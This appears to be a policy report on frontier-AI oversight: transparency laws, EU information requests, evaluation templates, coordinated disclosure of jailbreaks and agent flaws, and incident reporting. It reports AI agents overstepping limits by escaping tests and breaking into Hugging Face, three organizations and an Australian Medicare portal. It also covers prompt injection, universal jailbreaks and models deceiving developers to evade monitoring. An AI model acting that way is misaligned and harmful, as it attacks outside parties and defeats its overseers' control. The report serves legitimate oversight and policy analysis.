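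Only the state authorities receive summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, by default every three months. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, whereas New York's RAISE Act requires the office to agree. The summaries may tell officials about models that the public cannot yet use, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But these laws give the state no general right to see the full assessment.

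Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. None of the three laws requires them to send the unredacted version to the authority automatically.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The developer must let the auditor see the unredacted documents and can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted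 version and send it to the state.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and met its reporting duties, not whether its tests were any good. An auditor could correctly find that a company ran every test it had promised, even if ten runs on an easy range could never have revealed the danger. State officials may request the audit report, but the developer can still redact it, so the private auditor will often know more than the officials.

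The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is unclear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 1 January 2027 for the law itself and 1 January 2028 for the transparency and audit duties. The act attaches the 2028 date to the framework and the audit but gives no separate date for transparency reports, so a cautious developer would publish the report for models it releases in 2027. New York's start date is 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the version in the state's collected laws.

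The possible penalties differ much more than the duties. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. State penalties can add up over several violations, and a lawsuit by an attorney general costs a company more than the fine. Still, a developer deciding how much effort to put into a report has a stronger financial reason to satisfy the EU than the states.

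The state laws also penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. This works only if the framework contains commitments specific enough to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development.

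The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, and companies may have revised their frameworks since. Low scores are unsurprising for a young industry judged by the standards of much older ones. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could reach 54 percent just by adopting the best practice already found among its competitors, so the companies had room to be more specific. The penalty discourages them from doing so, because each added commitment is another they could be penalized for breaking.

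### The Commission's first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, European officials have had the power to demand documents from developers instead of relying only on what developers choose to report. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had confirmed the Commission's first requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August.

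Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Other accounts combine the two, such as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear how many had to explain their safety testing.

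Lawyers also describe the requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". In the parts of the Act that deal with AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but for general-purpose models, Article 91 allows the Commission to require the documents and information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer would be unwise to ignore a request because of its title.

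If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the requests as a step that may precede a formal investigation. On 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who reports the remark in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), considers it new for the Commission to mention recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

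As of October the Commission was still reading the answers, so this does not mean it had found a violation. Arab 48 also notes that models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period. An official comparing two developers therefore has to check when each model came out before concluding that one developer has failed to submit something.

These requests are more useful to a regulator than a system card because the regulator chooses the questions, but they are slower. The Commission asked in August and was still reviewing the replies in October, by which time the companies had released new models. It could save time by asking companies to include test details in the Model Report, before release.

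### Standard templates

Two developers can run similar tests and report them so differently that nobody can compare the results. One may count a success if any of ten attempts succeeds, while another reports the average over all attempts. With a standard template, each would have to state its scoring rule, and a small agency could see at once which developer had made ten attempts and which had made a hundred.

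STREAM, a checklist for describing evaluations in model reports, provides a template for part of this work. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it after consulting experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports on chemical and biological tests with the checklist. It argues that developers sometimes test in a hurry, and that more detailed reports would let outside experts find problems and suggest better methods.

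Lawmakers have mostly avoided prescribing a format. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries to make claims about a model easier to verify, but a machine-readable summary can still be vague. New York has the most room to go further because its new office can consider additional reporting requirements without another law.

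Companies may learn to complete a template without testing their models thoroughly. A developer can give an exact number of runs and a correct margin of error for a test it chose because the model would do badly. Staff may spend their time filling in the template instead of looking for problems it doesn't cover. An outdated template would also direct attention to dangers that were already known when it was written. Before 2026, few people would have included a line for unrequested attacks on software projects outside a test, which UK AISI later found in GPT-6 Astra. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and a fixed list of categories could make that worse.

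This objection applies mainly to the parts of a report that require judgment. The checkpoint, number of runs, computing budget and active safeguards are facts, and a developer has no legitimate reason to describe them in its own way. A template could require these facts for every test and leave the developer to explain in prose which threats it considered, why it chose its tests and what it decided. It could also include a question about what the developer looked for outside the usual categories. An agency could discourage selective reporting by asking for a list of all the dangerous-capability tests the developer ran, then requesting the full records of a few chosen at random.

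Specific entries would also make the existing laws easier to enforce. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company could defend "our testing found no serious risk" as a reasonable opinion even if the testing was limited. If it also had to report that it made ten attempts with the safeguards on, officials could judge the claim, and a false number would be much harder to excuse.

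## Turning findings into fixes, standards and tools that protect users

Test results can show officials where a model's safeguards are weak, but users are no safer until the developer repairs the weakness and someone checks the repair. Software companies have a routine for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and both publish once users can protect themselves. Under CISA's five-step *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency tries to disclose a flaw at the same time as the maker and the finder. If the maker does not respond, CISA may publish after as little as 45 days.

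Developers and government evaluators follow a similar routine for AI models, although NIST's notices about its agreements mention no deadline for repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the most detailed public accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI in two posts on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm the work, but they give no figures of their own and refer readers to the companies' posts.

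### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it can operate a web browser, run code and connect to services such as Google Drive. Someone who hijacked it could therefore do much more damage than someone who tricked an ordinary chatbot.

CAISI studied OpenAI's agent before release and attacked the released version afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to.

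CAISI at first underrated the flaws because other protections in the product seemed to make them useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the sequence worked about half the time. A team that rated each flaw separately, as an ordinary software bug, would probably have put both near the bottom of its list. Evaluators should therefore rate a flaw by the worst thing an attacker could do by combining it with others, and revise the rating as they learn more.

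CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company can fix flaws this quickly when it runs the product on its own servers, because one change protects every user. When customers such as hospitals and banks install the software themselves, each one has to apply the fix.

Because the attack succeeds only about 50 percent of the time, a developer also has to try it several times to check such a report. An engineer who tries it once has an even chance of seeing it fail and may dismiss the report, while five independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of reproducing it at least once. After the repair, the developer needs many more attempts, since a partial fix may only make the attack succeed less often. Even if 50 attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be about 7 percent, which is too high for a flaw that exposes people's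 accounts.

OpenAI did not report whether anyone had used the flaws against customers before the fix, or whether CAISI repeated the attack afterward. Customers would want to know both, but especially the first, because the fix does not help people whose accounts attackers have already entered.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Each time UK AISI broke through a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

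UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies. It also trained its classifiers further and closed monitoring gaps caused by configuration faults. It then used the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found to test whether its monitoring had improved.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, AISI staff needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and closed the account. This is better evidence than a count of repairs because it reflects how hard the attack had become. Figures such as the hours of work each jailbreak took in May and in August would make the evidence stronger.

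UK AISI also had advantages that a criminal would lack. OpenAI had switched off its account bans for the tests and let the institute read its safety monitor's reasoning. Some of the flaws would have been much harder to find from outside, so they were less urgent than they first appeared. A developer still has to fix them, since an attacker who finds a jailbreak can post it online, where people with no skill can use it.

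Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that check what users send to Claude and what it sends back. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses. It responded to a more serious jailbreak by restructuring the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. At the time of the post, it was still using the most recent jailbreak to make improvements. It published no repair times or success rates before and after the changes.

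Anthropic decided to restructure, and developers face the same choice between a patch and a redesign after most serious findings. A patch is quick but may stop only the attack in the report, while a redesign can remove the underlying weakness but takes longer and may introduce new faults. It is usually safest to patch first and redesign afterwards, with a retest after each. The retest should include variations on the original attack, because a filter that blocks one version may miss the next. It should also include harmless requests. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra refused more dangerous requests than its predecessor but also more harmless ones, which a developer could miss by checking only the attacks.

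Fixes like these are never final. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the successor to the filters the governments tested, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its browser agent in December 2025 after its own testers found a new class of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI expected such attacks to continue. From its work with the two governments, Anthropic learned that outside teams found more complex flaws when they worked on a system over time, and that public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, brought in more reports and a wider variety of them.

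### Who learns about a flaw, and when

Both companies published their findings after making the main fixes. OpenAI disclosed what attackers could do with the ChatGPT Agent flaws and how often the attack worked, but not in enough detail for a reader to repeat it. Anthropic described the methods in more detail, which helps other developers look for the same weaknesses but also gives attackers ideas.

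Developers and governments can avoid arguments about this by agreeing on the order of disclosure in advance. The following arrangement adapts the software routine to AI models.

| Audience | What it should receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's security team | Everything needed to repeat the attack, including the model version and settings | Immediately |
| Government agencies that protect likely targets | Severity, who is exposed and the expected repair date | Once the developer has reproduced the attack |
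| Other developers | Enough to test their own models for the same weakness | Before publication |
| Affected users | What was at risk and what they should do | When the fix is in place, or earlier if they can protect themselves |
| The public | The kind of flaw, its severity, the repair time and the result of the retest | After the retest |

Other developers need to know about a jailbreak before the public does, because many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement gives its members a way to warn each other, but a developer outside the Forum may learn of the flaw only when the public does. A disclosure deadline like CISA's 45 days would also help, but it would have to be flexible, because publishing an unfixed way to get weapons information would harm people who had no influence over the developer's delay. When the deadline passed, the evaluator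 could inform more officials instead of the public.

### Inspect, NIST's guidance and the Forum's resources

Shared tools and standards could protect more people than a repair to one product does, by making it easier for every developer to find the same weakness.

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free of charge in May 2024. A test designer supplies the tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring rule. Inspect runs the test on a model, can run the model's commands in a sandbox, and records each step. Another team can then run the same test on a different model, and a developer that receives the record of a failure can see where the failure began. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had moved its measurements from an in-house system to Inspect by January 2026.

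METR's decision to switch to Inspect is good evidence that the software is useful to evaluators, since a specialist organization would be unlikely to switch to a tool that did not work. The benefit to users is harder to establish because it depends on which tests people run with Inspect, from hacking exercises to checks on harmful advice, and on whether developers act on the results.

NIST has published guidance on misuse and evaluation. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second draft, January 2025) is for companies that build or distribute powerful general-purpose models. NIST advises them to anticipate how someone might misuse a model, measure the risk, protect the weights from theft, address the risk before release and respond to misuse afterwards. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (draft, January 2026) is for anyone who runs tests that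 a program can score. It covers how to choose and run a test and how to analyze and report the results, so it could help prevent the vague reports that officials now receive.

Companies can ignore both documents, and those that follow them don't have to say so. Neither draft is based on a comparison showing that companies that took this advice had less misuse than those that didn't. The guidance is useful mainly as a common reference. A small agency can ask a developer which of NIST's practices it followed instead of writing its own list.

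The Frontier Model Forum's resources concern dual-use prompts. For example, a hospital's security engineer and a criminal might both ask how to exploit a flaw in the same medical software. If a model refuses every such question to avoid helping the criminal, it also leaves the engineer without help. The Forum's *Progress Update* says the resources cover cyber and biological risks. They include sets of test questions and documents on emerging practice for a model's outputs.

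The Forum said in February 2026 that it hoped to tell the public more about the resources later in the year, but it has also said that some of its tools will be too sensitive to publish. It has not reported how members' models performed before and after members used the resources. Publishing how often the models answered dangerous requests and refused harmless ones, before and after, would show whether the resources helped without revealing the test questions to attackers.

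### Testing for federal buyers

In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) test AI models before agencies use them. GSA does much of the US government's central purchasing. The work supports USAi, which NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes as a secure AI platform and a purchasing toolbox for agencies. Federal staff can use it to try tools for chatting, writing code and summarizing documents. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks for GSA and run hands-on tests.

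Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* (2026) explains that the agencies want a consistent way to measure how well a model works before an agency relies on it. This would first benefit federal employees and the people they serve. If a model leaves out an important fact when it summarizes a disability claim, the applicant may lose money without knowing that the agency used AI.

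*GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. These figures measure adoption but do not show whether CAISI's tests kept a bad model out of an agency or caused a developer to improve one. Evidence of either would do more to justify the agreement.

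Unlike voluntary testing, the agreement does give the government a simple response to a bad result, because an agency can decline to buy the model. But GSA also presents the agreement as a way to help agencies adopt AI faster. Testers who are supposed to speed up adoption may find it hard to recommend a delay. GSA could reduce this pressure by setting a minimum standard before it sees the scores and recording every model that fails it.

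### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The June 2026 order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The administration launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reported that AI companies, security companies, banks and utilities would use it to coordinate their work, but that the White House would not name the participants. *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* (The Record) added that open-source software providers were taking part.

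Gold Eagle handles flaws in ordinary software that people have found with the help of AI. The order does not mention weaknesses in AI models themselves, so a chatbot jailbreak would not obviously belong there. The system checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and sends qualifying reports to VINCE, the platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the system as a supplement to existing disclosure programs. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that companies should still report traditional vulnerabilities directly through VINCE and active attacks through the usual incident channels.

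Google's data show the need to sort reported software flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, but attackers targeted one flaw discovered by an AI agent within four days of its disclosure. A clearinghouse could do far more good by identifying the few flaws that attackers will want than by forwarding thousands of others.

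Fixing flaws may be a bigger bottleneck than finding them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to help security researchers find software flaws with its models, had claimed 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's public register listed 7,349 of the findings. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276 entries, of which 217 were publicly marked as fixed. That is 4 percent of the remaining entries and 0.6 percent of all claimed findings.

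Maintainers may have fixed more flaws than the register shows, and many of the reports were recent. But Anthropic said in October that it did not have enough people to check its findings. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Large numbers of unchecked reports can delay volunteer maintainers' most important repairs. Gold Eagle would help if it stopped false reports before they reached maintainers.

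It probably lacks the staff to do so. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the disclosure expert Katie Moussouris said that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for a program of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's response to vulnerabilities, was also leaving the agency. Alex Stamos, a security executive, argued that the government should rebuild CISA instead of giving the Treasury a task it has little experience with.

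Moussouris also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. In November, hackers broke into some systems at the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* does not connect the breach to Gold Eagle, and the clearinghouse's reports go to a platform outside the Treasury. Companies will still want to know how the government protects their reports. They also face legal uncertainty. The 2015 law that shields them when they share cyber threat information runs only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has voted to extend it to 2035.

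At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, without which nobody could tell whether the program had helped. The most useful measure would be the time from a report until most users have installed the fix, compared with the time for similar flaws that never went through Gold Eagle. A count of reports would mainly show how busy the system was.

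### Everyday harms

Most of this work concerns hacking and weapons, but some of it protects ordinary people directly. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent could have given an attacker access to a user's accounts. CAISI found them because its staff understood both conventional hacking and AI. A patch for a bank's software also protects the bank's customers.

Government evaluators test much less for harms that involve no attack, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging a lonely person to depend on it, or treating job applicants differently because of their names. When the British government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though it also announced a team to study criminal misuse. NIST's priorities have shifted as well. When it introduced the first draft of its misuse guidance in July 2024, it mentioned child sexual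 abuse material and intimate images made without consent alongside biological weapons and hacking. CAISI now focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Developers do some testing for these harms. Anthropic says it works with outside experts to test models on a variety of policy topics, and other developers run their own tests. In a UK AISI survey of people in Britain, about a third said they had used AI for emotional support in the previous year. The survey shows how many people could be affected, but it didn't measure how well models respond to them. On 11 September 2025, a day before OpenAI and Anthropic published their posts, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC was asking for the companies' own evidence and was not testing the products itself.

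There is a reasonable case for this division of labor. Only governments have classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, while a university or consumer group can test a chatbot's medical advice through the ordinary interface. A biological attack could also kill a great many people at once, so a small testing body has good reason to start with that risk. But outside researchers normally get a model only after release, when millions of people may already be using it. They also can't see the long conversations in which emotional dependence develops, because the developer holds those records.

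Testing for these harms would require different methods. A jailbreak either works or fails within one session, but a chatbot's effect on a teenager may build up over months, and each reply may look harmless on its own. Evaluators would need the version customers use, with its memory and safeguards switched on, and would have to simulate long relationships or follow volunteers over time. A few weeks of pre-release access is long enough to test medical advice but not to study dependence.

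A health or consumer regulator could do this instead of CAISI or UK AISI. The developer could give the regulator access to the model at the same time as the security evaluators, and agree to share anonymous usage data for a year afterwards. The regulator would not need the weights or a version with reduced safeguards, so the developer would take on much less security risk than it already accepts for hacking tests.

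## Reporting incidents to public authorities

A developer that finds a flaw in testing can often fix it before it hurts anyone. Once a model has injured someone or broken into another organization's computers, the developer must also decide whom to tell and how soon, unless a law specifies this. Lawmakers writing such a law must choose which events count, when the deadline starts, who receives the report, and how much the first report may leave unresolved. When AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organizations' systems in 2026, those choices largely determined whether the developers had to tell anyone.

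### Which events count

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as the texts published by AGORA and the New York State Senate show. A frontier developer must report four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
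- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign spy stole the weights of a very dangerous model, neither law would require the developer to report the theft until someone was injured as a result. If an agent escaped from a test and entered a hospital's network without hurting any patients, the developer would not have to report the loss of control either. Most cyberattacks fall far short of the casualties or the $1 billion in damage that both laws require for a catastrophic risk.

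Under the state laws, a model's deception of its own developer is the only incident reportable without any injury or damage. This is the only way the laws cover near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The coverage is narrow, because an agent that tricks another company's staff does not qualify. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether the behavior shows a greater catastrophic risk.

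According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code treats an incident as serious if someone dies or suffers grave physical or mental harm, if critical infrastructure is permanently disrupted, or if there is a major security breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights. Companies that sign the code also agree to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong because, as Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the evidence of what led up to an incident is scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company notices the incident.

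The AI Act also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that Article 73 covers these systems, while Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the AI Office. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the Article 73 deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days if someone may have died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a company builds a high-risk product on a frontier model, both the company and the model's developer may therefore have to report the same accident.

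### Deadlines, recipients and first reports

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches |
| Start of the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | The developer becomes aware |
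| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | AI Office and national authorities |
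| Later updates | Optional | Optional | Required until the incident is resolved |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. That version aligned many definitions with California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure. Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, although New York penalizes only large developers for failing to report.

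When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from the day the developer discovers it. SB 53 does not define discovery, so if an automatic monitor flags an event on 1 March and an engineer confirms it on 20 March, the developer could argue that the 15 days began on 20 March. New York's wording leaves less room for this argument, because the deadline also runs from when the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The European code goes further for critical infrastructure, where ALLAI notes that a developer must report within two days even if it only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the disruption.

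A first report under the state laws can be short enough for a developer to write in an hour, just after confirming an incident. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and says whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, count the victims or describe a repair, and may file an amended report later.

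But since amendments are optional, an official may never learn the cause of an incident. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require developers to answer follow-up questions. The RAISE Act lets New York's new office consider requiring further information after an incident, which can close this gap. In Europe, companies that sign the code must keep sending updates.

Californian officials receive reports through a confidential portal. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, both developers and members of the public can use it. The officials may, but need not, pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. New York's office has similar discretion. Neither law requires the developer to tell the organization whose systems its model entered, although data-protection law or a contract might.

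Both states could also accept a federal reporting scheme in place of their own if its standards were at least equivalent. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California's law has no such provision, so the state could stop learning about incidents at companies based there.

The public will see only anonymous summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. If California's summary covers only critical safety incidents as the law defines them, it may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

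### Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches

That incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face gave the first public notice of it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. A reporting deadline could not have helped during the four days in between, because OpenAI had nothing to report until it connected the attack with its test.

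California later said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This looks like a fair reading of a narrow definition. There were no reports of injuries, and nothing suggested damage near $1 billion. The agents had escaped from their test, but to make the attack reportable they would have had to deceive OpenAI itself and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A stricter regulator might have argued that a successful escape followed by a real attack showed such a risk.

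Even if New York's RAISE Act had been in force, its shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the act uses the same definition. The attack fits the European code much better because the code specifically mentions cyberattacks. But the agents were working in an internal test and attacked an American company, so the AI Office might first have had to establish that European law applied.

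Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in 2024 when he vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, although it had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

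This would address a weakness, because a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. But the quoted proposal concerns monitoring, and unless lawmakers also widened the definition of a reportable incident, a company could detect and record such an attack and still have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

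At least three months therefore passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the public disclosure, but Anthropic may have known about the breaches for months or only for days. Going by California's answer about Hugging Face, SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because the breaches caused no known injuries. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them, although it did so two weeks after Hugging Face had drawn wide attention to the subject.

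### The Australian Medicare portal

The dates are clearest in a smaller incident, because the Australian government had to release its correspondence. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government rated the impact as low.

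Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* bases its timeline on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages released on 23 November. All dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
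| 11 September | Agency staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Many accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), date the access to 18 June, which was the date in the United States. Counting from then until 10 September gives 84 days, but the true interval was 83 days because the two dates are in different time zones.

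OpenAI did not know about the breach for much of that time. It found the incident in August, while searching through billions of past agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It learned of the breach between 1 and 12 August, so it waited 29 to 40 days before telling the government.

Counted from 12 August, American reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days would have expired on 13, 15 and 27 August. OpenAI's e-mail arrived 14 days after the last of these.

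None of these deadlines clearly applied, however. The breach caused no injury and no great damage, so it was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53, and it posed no imminent risk to life, which the 24-hour rule requires. The RAISE Act, which uses the same definition, was not yet in force. The European code might treat unauthorized access to a government server as a serious breach, but this breach was minor and took place outside the EU. Even if all three had applied, OpenAI would have sent its reports to California, New York and Brussels, and Services Australia would have heard only if an official in one of those places had told it.

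The longest delay, of up to 54 days, came before OpenAI noticed anything. Lawmakers cannot shorten that delay with a reporting deadline that starts at discovery. They would have to require monitoring, or start the deadline at the event itself and accept that companies will sometimes break the law without knowing it.

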